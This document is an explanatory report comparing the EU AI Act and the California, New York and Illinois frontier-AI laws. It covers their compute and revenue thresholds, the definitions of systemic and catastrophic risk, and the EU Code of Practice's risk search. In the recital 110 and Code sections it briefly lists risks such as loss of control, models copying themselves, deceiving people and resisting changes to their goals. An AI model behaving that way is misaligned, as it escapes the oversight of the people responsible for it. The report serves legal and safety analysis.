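# Which large-scale risks AI laws require developers to assess, and how the laws define them

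## Which laws make AI developers assess large-scale risks?

Four laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. As of 6 December 2026, the EU and California laws apply. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its main risk-assessment duty doesn't apply until 1 January 2028. China, South Korea and other Asian countries have their own rules. The US Congress has not passed a law of this kind.

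All four laws concern general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that trains such a model and makes it available is the "provider" in EU law and the "developer" in US law.

### Rules for a use and rules for a model

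Much of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems used for a particular purpose. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters, for example, is high-risk. A system's purpose largely determines what harm it can do. CV-sorting software can reject applicants unfairly, so lawmakers know in advance whom it may hurt and can write requirements to match.

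A general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model can rank CVs in one customer's software, write code for a hacker, or answer a chemist's questions about nerve agents. If a law only told developers to "assess the risks" of such a model, they would have no clear point at which to stop, or could stop wherever they liked. The laws therefore have to define which harms count. The AI Act uses the term systemic risk, which the European Commission briefly describes as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. The three states use the term catastrophic risk, which they define by a minimum amount of harm from a single incident and by the model's part in causing it.

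One product can fall under both sets of EU rules. Suppose a software firm builds a CV sorter on a large laboratory's model. The laboratory must assess the model's systemic risks and give the firm documentation of what the model can and cannot do. The firm answers for the hiring tool. The supervisors usually differ too. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the AI Office, a part of the Commission, oversees the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most AI systems. (The AI Office keeps the systems that a model's own provider builds on it.)

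The two sets of rules also apply from different dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for recruitment software to 2 December 2027. Headlines about a delayed AI Act refer to that change. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

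### The four laws and their dates

| Law | Whom it covers | Applies from | Core duty | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 training operations) or designation by the Commission | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before that date | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and misuse | Applies to newer models |
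| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers: a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk; publish summaries of risk assessments | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Not yet |
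| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, by the same two figures | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; hire an independent auditor every year | Not yet |

The EU entries follow the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers. California's SB 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in the AGORA database of AI laws. By default, new California statutes take effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period, which would be 1 January 2026 for SB 53.

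New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article and moved the date the law takes effect to 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still showed that date on 10 November.

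New York amended the RAISE Act to replace its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Figures from the older version still circulate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client memo from the law firm Skadden, attributes to New York a test of more than $100 million in computing costs, which the amended statute does not contain.

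The state laws share most of their vocabulary. A frontier model is a foundation model (broadly, the American counterpart of a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In its safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

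Only large frontier developers need a framework. In California, a start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, the duties of a large developer apply to it from 1 January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

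The American duty is also less direct than the European one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models and assess systemic risks. The state laws require developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must then carry out the assessments their own frameworks describe.

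The state laws still differ in a few ways. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that New York limits its law to models with a connection to the state and exempts universities doing academic research, while California does neither. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the required annual audit as the main new feature of the Illinois law.

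The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework and the audit from 1 January 2028 but gives no date for the transparency report, so on a plain reading developers must produce transparency reports from 1 January 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois does not require until a year later. This gap may matter little in practice, since the same companies will already have frameworks under California law.

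### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Both 10^25 and 10^26 count training compute: the arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that computers perform while a model learns from its data. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out at about 10^25. To reach 10^26 a developer might train 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are later rounds of training, add to the total, and the state statutes count them expressly.

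A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is covered by the EU presumption but not by any of the three state laws, whose threshold is ten times higher.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that because larger models trained on more data have tended to be more capable at more tasks. Compute also has practical advantages, most of which are reflected in criteria set out in California's statute. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law covers it, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance, whereas capability tests give results only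 once there is a model to test. Outside verification is harder when a company doesn't disclose its training figures.

Compute thresholds can misclassify models in both directions. The Commission's guidelines treat a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an exception from them for models that exceed that figure but can only transcribe speech. The more serious error is to miss a dangerous model, which may fall below a fixed threshold as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

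Under EU law, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it, and it can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The state statutes don't give anyone the power to designate individual models. California's department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also falls into this class if the Commission decides, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on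 its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel.

The 10^25 threshold is part of the capability route. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, and it is up to the provider to argue otherwise. A model below the threshold still meets the definition if technical evaluations show that it has such capabilities. The threshold has not changed since the Act's adoption.

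Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan their training runs, so they may know this early. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that a provider may have to notify before training is complete.

In the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties count from the day the model crossed the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment later. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that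 the Commission also has to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its developer from the AI Act's requirement to assess systemic risks. The Act relieves open-source providers of some paperwork, but only for models without systemic risk.

The laws mostly don't cover companies that modify another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, computing power on the scale of the 10^26 threshold. A firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore seems to be exempt, but the wording leaves some doubt because the statutes also count "the original training run" toward a model's total.

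### Law, code and bill

Article 55 and the three state statutes are binding, but the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary. Providers can follow its measures to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties and must persuade the Commission that it meets them adequately by other means. The Commission's guidelines, which set out the one-third rule, are also not binding. The Commission bases its enforcement on its own interpretation of the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

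The American states have no official code of this sort. Their nearest equivalent is the safety framework. Although the company writes the framework itself, a large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the statute.

Utah's HB 286 used the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it imposes no duties because it did not become law. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House declared its opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) names only California, New York and Illinois as states with enacted laws on frontier models.

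The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would cover developers above 10^26 operations and bar states from placing new substantive obligations on them in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That could displace much of the three state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. The bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

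President Trump has tried other ways to restrain state AI laws, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The start dates in New York and Illinois have not changed.

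## What makes a risk "systemic" under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers' duty to assess and mitigate risks under Article 55 covers only systemic risks, so the article does not require even the provider of the most powerful model to look for harms outside this definition.

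The definition is in Article 3(65), and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full text. It is one long sentence with four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact must come either from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole.
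- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

The definition of systemic risk relies on two shorter definitions. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely event can still be a serious risk if it would kill many people. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the Digital Omnibus changed other definitions in July 2026, but not these three.

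Article 3(65) sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of deaths, euros or users, so providers must first judge for themselves what "significant" and "at scale" mean.

### Market impact and the value chain

Reach means how widely businesses and people use a model. In Article 3(65), "their reach" could refer to the models or to their capabilities. Recital 111 suggests it refers to the models, because it mentions a model's impact on the internal market "due to its reach". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) lists 10,000 registered business users as one of the Act's indicators of reach. A very widely used model could therefore affect the market significantly even if nobody can identify a particular harm to health or rights. To count as systemic, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

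The other ground is harm to one of the five interests. The harm need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider can't wait for an incident before it counts a risk. Read literally, however, the definition also requires the harm to have a significant impact on the Union market. A model that makes it much easier to intimidate local politicians, for example, would clearly harm rights and society without any obvious effect on the market.

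Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe two readings of the market requirement in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. On the economic reading, only commercial effects count. The Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, supports this reading because it gives the EU power to harmonise rules for the internal market. On the wider reading, which they prefer, fundamental rights are part of what makes up the market, so serious harm to rights is itself an effect on the market. They concede that the wording is inconclusive.

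The wider reading fits the Act's own examples better, since these include harm to democratic processes. The choice between the two readings will often make no difference, because most very large harms also cause economic loss. Hacker and colleagues give the example of biased hiring software, which keeps qualified people out of jobs and so distorts the labour market. The choice matters most for harms like the intimidation of politicians, where the economic loss is small or indirect.

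Even with the market requirement, a provider can't ignore attacks outside Europe, because a model sold in the EU that can help criminals shut down a hospital network in Brazil can also help them shut down one in Portugal.

The value chain runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If 2,000 companies build on one model and someone finds a way to switch off its safeguards, the weakness may appear in all their products at once.

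Biological weapons are harder to fit under this clause. One attacker might use one product once, and the disease would then spread from person to person rather than from company to company. If the harm itself had to spread through the value chain, the definition would exclude a risk that the legislature plainly had in mind. It makes more sense to read the clause as requiring the risk to spread that way, because every product built on the model may offer the same dangerous help.

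### What recital 110 adds

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislature's reasons. They are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. The Commission therefore can't fine a provider for ignoring recital 110, but it can use the recital to argue that a risk falls under Article 3(65), and then enforce Article 55.

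The European Commission's *Recital 110* page has the full text. The recital begins with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, democratic processes or economic security. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that don't follow human intent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons
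- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and privacy harms that threaten democratic values and human rights
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community

The list is open, so a provider can't dismiss a risk merely because the recital omits it. A listed risk must still meet the conditions in Article 3(65) to count as systemic. Discrimination is on the list, for example, but a model that sometimes gives a biased answer doesn't create a systemic risk unless the problem meets those conditions. The last item suggests that harm on roughly the scale of a single city can be enough.

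Recital 110 also lists conditions that influence these risks, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily users can remove its guardrails. Providers of equally capable models may therefore face different systemic risks. For example, a provider that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), rather than offering access only through its own servers, has to consider what happens once someone removes the guardrails.

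### Intimate images and the words "specific to"

The hardest part of the definition to interpret is "specific to", because it is unclear whether a risk can be specific to the most advanced capabilities if much weaker models also create it. Sexual deepfakes of real people, made without their consent, are an example. Small image models can produce them, and Hacker and colleagues cite such "nudification" as a severe harm from models well behind the frontier. Larger models can produce them too. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated images of this kind at scale on the social network X.

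Many small image tools fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model that can only fill in missing parts of pictures, even if its training used 10^24 operations, ten times the usual threshold for a general-purpose model. A model that can only remove clothing from photographs would presumably be excluded for the same reason. The dispute over "specific to" is therefore mainly about whether large providers must assess this risk in their own models.

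Hacker and colleagues set out three possible readings. On the narrowest, a risk is systemic only if less advanced models do not pose that category of risk at all. This would exclude intimate images, but also almost every other risk, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism. It would also contradict the examples in recital 110.

On a more moderate reading, a category of risk can be systemic even if it exists in older models, provided the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced ones. This fits Article 3(2), which defines risk in terms of probability and severity, since both come in degrees. It also fits recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Suppose one in 10,000 would-be attackers could make a dangerous pathogen with an older model's help, and one in 500 could with a frontier model's.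 The risk is 20 times higher, so it is specific to the frontier model's capabilities. Now suppose 95 of 100 people who want to make a sexual deepfake succeed with a free, small model, and 98 succeed with a frontier model. The risk is high in both cases, but the frontier model adds little to it. Hacker and colleagues accept that on this reading such a risk is not systemic, however serious it is.

On the broadest reading, a capability qualifies if the most advanced models have it, even if other models do too. Generating images would qualify. If the other conditions in Article 3(65) are met, providers would then have to consider intimate images, along with large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false output presented as fact).

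| Risk | Category must be new | Level must be much higher | Capability may be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Probably out | In, if frontier models give much more help | In |
| Intimate images | Out | Doubtful | In |
| Large-scale discrimination | Out | Disputed; evidence on model size and bias is mixed | In |
| Hallucinations | Out | Doubtful; error rates fall as models improve | In |

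Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader law, but they conclude that the comparison of levels is the correct reading of the current text. Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if everyday text or image generation qualified. They add that the Commission's guidelines treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. Recital 111 also supports this reading, because it attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

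Even so, comparing levels of risk does not give a clear answer for intimate images. If only picture quality counts, small models may be almost as dangerous as large ones. But a frontier model inside a popular social network reaches millions of people who would never install an image model on their own computers, which makes abuse more likely. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination, pointing out that advanced models have more users and are trusted more.

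The obvious reply is that a large audience comes from distribution, not capability. Article 3(65) mentions reach separately, as a source of market impact, and does not offer it as a substitute for being "specific to" high-impact capabilities. On the article's text alone, this reply seems stronger. But recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with both capabilities and reach, which gives the Commission some basis for treating reach as relevant. A provider whose image generator has few users has a fairly good case for leaving intimate images out of its assessment, but the case is weaker for one that builds its generator into a social network.

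The EU's Digital Omnibus has since prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban covers systems, so it applies whether or not the underlying model is among the most advanced. The meaning of "specific to" remains open for other harms that small models can also cause, such as mass-produced disinformation.

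### A definition that moves with the frontier

Article 3(64) compares each model with the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model that matched them in 2024 may be far behind by the end of 2026, although neither the model nor its users have changed. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target because a model can lose its status as systemically risky while its risks stay the same. If progress slowed and many models reached a similar level, it would also be unclear which were the "most advanced".

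The compute threshold makes the class more stable. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations stays above the threshold as it ages, so it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But providers of older models can rebut this presumption more easily as the most advanced models improve. Carey put the number of models above the threshold at about 25 in 2025.

The Commission must keep the threshold up to date, which could mean lowering or raising it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers exceed 10^25, which is a reason to raise it if the class is to contain only the most advanced models.

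"Most advanced" could be read as referring to the models of 2024, when the Act entered into force. A model would then not leave the class because a competitor released a more advanced one. But the class would grow every year until it included many ordinary models, and a fixed reference point is hard to reconcile with the Commission's duty to follow the state of the art.

The list of systemic risks can also change. Suppose that in 2025 only the best models gave useful help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and that by 2027 cheap models give the same help. If the best models offer no more help than the cheap ones by then, the risk is no longer specific to the best models. It would no longer meet the definition, even though more people could cause the harm.

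A model's classification may also not match the risk it poses. Hacker and colleagues argue that advanced capabilities alone should not put a model in the systemic-risk class, since a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no such risk. Article 51 offers them little support, because high-impact capabilities are enough to meet one of its alternative conditions. Conversely, the Commission can designate a model because its "impact" is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. The provider would then have to assess systemic risks, yet it could argue that no risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities its model lacks.

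There is also no settled way to measure high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offered a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission's research service that doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

### Is the definition too vague or too narrow?

Legal scholars disagree about what is wrong with Article 3(65), though few defend its drafting. In April 2026, a team from the University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law & AI launched a commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). The commentary sets out the strongest arguments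 on each side and doesn't argue for a single reading throughout.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, considers the definition's use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and redundant, according to a summary of the paper, the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. Karathanasis worries that providers will exploit the confusion, for instance by admitting that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic.

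The terms "high-impact capabilities" and "significant impact" are confusingly similar but not redundant. "High-impact capabilities" compares a model with other models, and the Act could have used "frontier capabilities" without changing the meaning. "Significant impact" describes consequences, and the Act doesn't define it. Karathanasis's worry about exploitation is better founded, because a provider can shorten its list of risks by choosing the economic reading of market impact or a strict reading of "specific to".

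Carey argues that the Act turns uncertainty about AI into a permanent legal category. Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it refers only to what the best models can do at the time. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, yet the provider needs to know its duties earlier. Carey also argues that because the Act doesn't specify in detail which risks count, it leaves much of that decision to the companies that create those risks, which are likely to favour risks they can measure.

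Part of this criticism is too strong. Article 51 allows a model below the compute threshold to enter the class through its tested capabilities or a Commission decision, so the threshold does not exclude the possibility that such models pose systemic risks, as Carey claims it does. Carey also calls the thresholds empty because they don't identify any risks. That is true of the number 10^25, but Article 3(65) and recital 110 supply some content. Carey's account of the Act's history suggests that a closed list of risks would have had its own problems, since ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating and did not fit the categories they had drafted.

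Article 3(65) does not define "significant", "specific to" or "at scale", and the provider is the first to interpret these terms. The Code of Practice limits this discretion by naming four risks that its signatories must always assess, but for other risks much still depends on the provider's own judgement.

The idea of systemic risk developed in financial law. A 2010 EU regulation defines it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The classic case is a bank failure that brings down other banks. Carey compares the AI Act with financial law and finds the Act's concept much wider, because it covers harm to democracy, health and rights as well as breakdowns inside a system. Hacker and colleagues make the same comparison but find the Act's concept too narrow, because the risk must come from the capabilities of the most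 advanced models.

Both are right, because Carey looks mainly at the harm and Hacker and colleagues look at its source. If 40 banks used mid-sized models from different companies, all trained on similar data, and every bank got a recommendation from its model to sell the same bonds on the same morning, a financial regulator would recognise a systemic risk at once. But no single model would have caused it and none would be at the frontier, so Article 3(65) of the AI Act would probably not apply. Hacker and colleagues also note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not similarly limit systemic risk to the most advanced services or to market effects.

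The Act combines the question of which risks are systemic with the question of which companies must assess them, and they propose separating the two. The definition of systemic risk would no longer mention the most advanced models or the Union market. A separate threshold, based on compute, capability or company size, could still exempt small firms from the assessment. The provider of a frontier model would then have to consider intimate images if they could cause harm on a large enough scale, and could no longer exclude them because smaller models can also generate them.

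## How does the EU Code of Practice decide which risks must be assessed?

The Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Each signatory also runs a procedure to identify other risks, which determines whether it must assess, for example, mass discrimination or harm to users' mental health.

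The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out both parts in Measure 2.1 of its Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of that chapter.

### The fixed list and the open search

A signatory must assess all four fixed risks. Even if its model is poor at chemistry and biology, it still has to analyse CBRN risk. Showing that the risk is low may take less work, because the Code ties the depth of scrutiny to the level of risk.

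For all other risks, Measure 2.1 prescribes a search in three steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic.
2. Analyse the characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and its sources.
3. Decide which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

The threshold for the list is low, since a risk qualifies if it "could" be systemic. When compiling the list, the signatory must consider general evidence, such as research literature and incident databases, and what it knows about its own and similar models, including near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office can't add a fifth risk to the fixed list on its own, but signatories must take into account any warning it publishes about a particular risk.

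The third step matters most. Signatories must develop scenarios for each risk they identify as systemic, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, but they don't have to do this for other risks. They go through the whole process at least once before placing a model on the market, and again in certain circumstances afterwards, though they can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

### Types of risk

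Appendix 1 contains the material for the search. Appendix 1.1 has five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the five interests in Article 3(65), so the types alone add little to the Act. The examples are more specific:

- major accidents, and harm to critical sectors or infrastructure
- harm to public mental health
- harm to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection
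- harm to the environment and to non-human welfare
- harm to economic security and democratic processes
- concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images

Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their lists. The Code uses "will" for commitments, so a company that never considered privacy or the environment would not have followed Measure 2.1. But a company can draw upon an example without adding it to its list. For instance, it might leave off non-human welfare after finding no plausible way for its model to harm animals on a large scale.

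### The nature of a systemic risk

Appendix 1.2 takes three "essential" characteristics of systemic risk from Article 3(65) of the AI Act: the link to high-impact capabilities, the impact on the Union market and the spread across the value chain. The Act requires a risk to have all three, and the word "essential" suggests that the Code does too, although the Code formally uses them only to "inform" the search for risks.

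The Code requires that the impact itself be able to spread through the value chain, whereas on the most sensible reading of Article 3(65) it is enough that the risk can. Signatories must assess CBRN risks either way, because these are on the Code's fixed list, but the stricter test could help a provider exclude some other risk, such as a single major accident. The AI Office could reply that, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

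There are also six "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

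The Code sets no minimum number of these and no way to weigh them. They can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, but they can't replace an essential characteristic.

This bears on the dispute over the words "specific to". Reach is only a contributing characteristic, so under the Code a provider doesn't have to treat a risk as systemic merely because its model is popular. A risk's increase with model capabilities is also only a contributing characteristic, so a slight increase is probably not enough to make the risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. This fits the reading that Hacker and colleagues consider correct, which requires the risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

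### Sources of risk

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities (things a model can do), such as operating autonomously, deceiving people or automating AI research. Ten are propensities (things a model tends to do), such as showing discriminatory bias or resisting changes to its goals. The other thirteen are affordances and circumstances, such as access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone can remove the guardrails.

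A source of risk can become a risk when it combines with others. For example, a model that can find software vulnerabilities helps people defend computer networks, but it becomes more dangerous if it can also run its own attacks through outside tools, and if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The list of sources, which is open-ended, helps providers look for such combinations.

### Settling doubts

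Under recital (i) of the chapter, signatories should interpret any unclear parts of Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the AI Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. They must also follow any guidance from the AI Office on the Act.

The definition of risk helps somewhat because it includes severity as well as probability. The definition of systemic risk helps less because many of the doubts come from unclear terms in it, such as "significant" and "specific to".

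Recital (g) supports including uncertain risks more strongly than recital (i), which contains no instruction to include a risk whenever signatories are unsure. Under recital (g), the precautionary principle applies to risks that science can't yet fully assess, and signatories should consider where current trends in adoption and research are leading.

### An example: emotional dependence on chatbots

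Suppose a provider's new model runs both a chatbot with 40 million regular users in the EU and 300 companion apps made by other firms. Some users come to depend on these products emotionally, withdraw from their friends and become depressed.

This risk belongs on the provider's list because public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1 and, with so many users, the harm could be systemic. The provider must include it even though it isn't one of the four fixed risks. The provider also can't leave the assessment to the firms that make the companion apps, because signatories accept that their assessments should cover software that others may foreseeably build the model into.

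The provider then considers the relevant sources of risk, including the model's ability to persuade, its ability to use speech as well as text, its number of users and the vulnerability of the people around it.

Two of the essential characteristics are fairly easy to establish. The impact can spread across the value chain, because all 300 apps may encourage dependence in the same way. It is also significant for the Union market if hundreds of thousands of people need treatment or miss work. The risk clearly grows with reach, which is one of the contributing characteristics. Speed is another, and it is harder to judge because the risk usually develops slowly, but a provider can change a chatbot's personality for all its users in a day.

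The difficult question is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because people can also become attached to much weaker chatbots. If 3 in 1,000 regular users became harmfully dependent on the new model, that would be 120,000 people, a serious public health problem. But if the rate were the same for older, weaker models, the new model's capabilities would have added nothing to the risk for each user. The provider could then reasonably conclude that the risk isn't systemic and lawfully stop assessing it.

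Suppose the new model's rate is 15 in 1,000, because it remembers months of conversation and is better at keeping people talking. That would be 600,000 people, and the risk to each user would be five times as high. The provider would find it very hard to justify stopping. The Code doesn't specify where the threshold lies between these two rates.

The provider may have no reliable figures, because dependence takes months to develop and lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots in the first place. Recital (g) makes it difficult to treat missing evidence as proof that the risk is low, and a provider that has not looked for evidence would struggle to show good faith. But if it has looked properly and found no sign that advanced models are worse, it has a defensible reason to stop.

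Even then, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, under Measure 10.1. They must also report serious incidents, including cases where their model led to serious harm to someone's mental health. The deadline is 15 days after they become aware of the model's involvement, or 10 days if someone died. They have to consider such incidents when they next compile their list of risks, so a series of incidents could force them to reconsider.

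### From six named risks to four

The fixed list was longer at first. The experts wrote three drafts before the final version and consulted companies, researchers and civil society groups on each. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. The second followed on 19 December, according to the Commission's announcement of the third.

| Version | Named risks | Large-scale discrimination | Automated AI research | Other risks |
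|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the list | On the list | Signatories "may" identify more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the list | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Signatories must consider a second list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | On a list for "potential consideration" | Part of loss of control | Signatories select those that are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
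| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | An example to draw upon | Part of loss of control | Three-step search |

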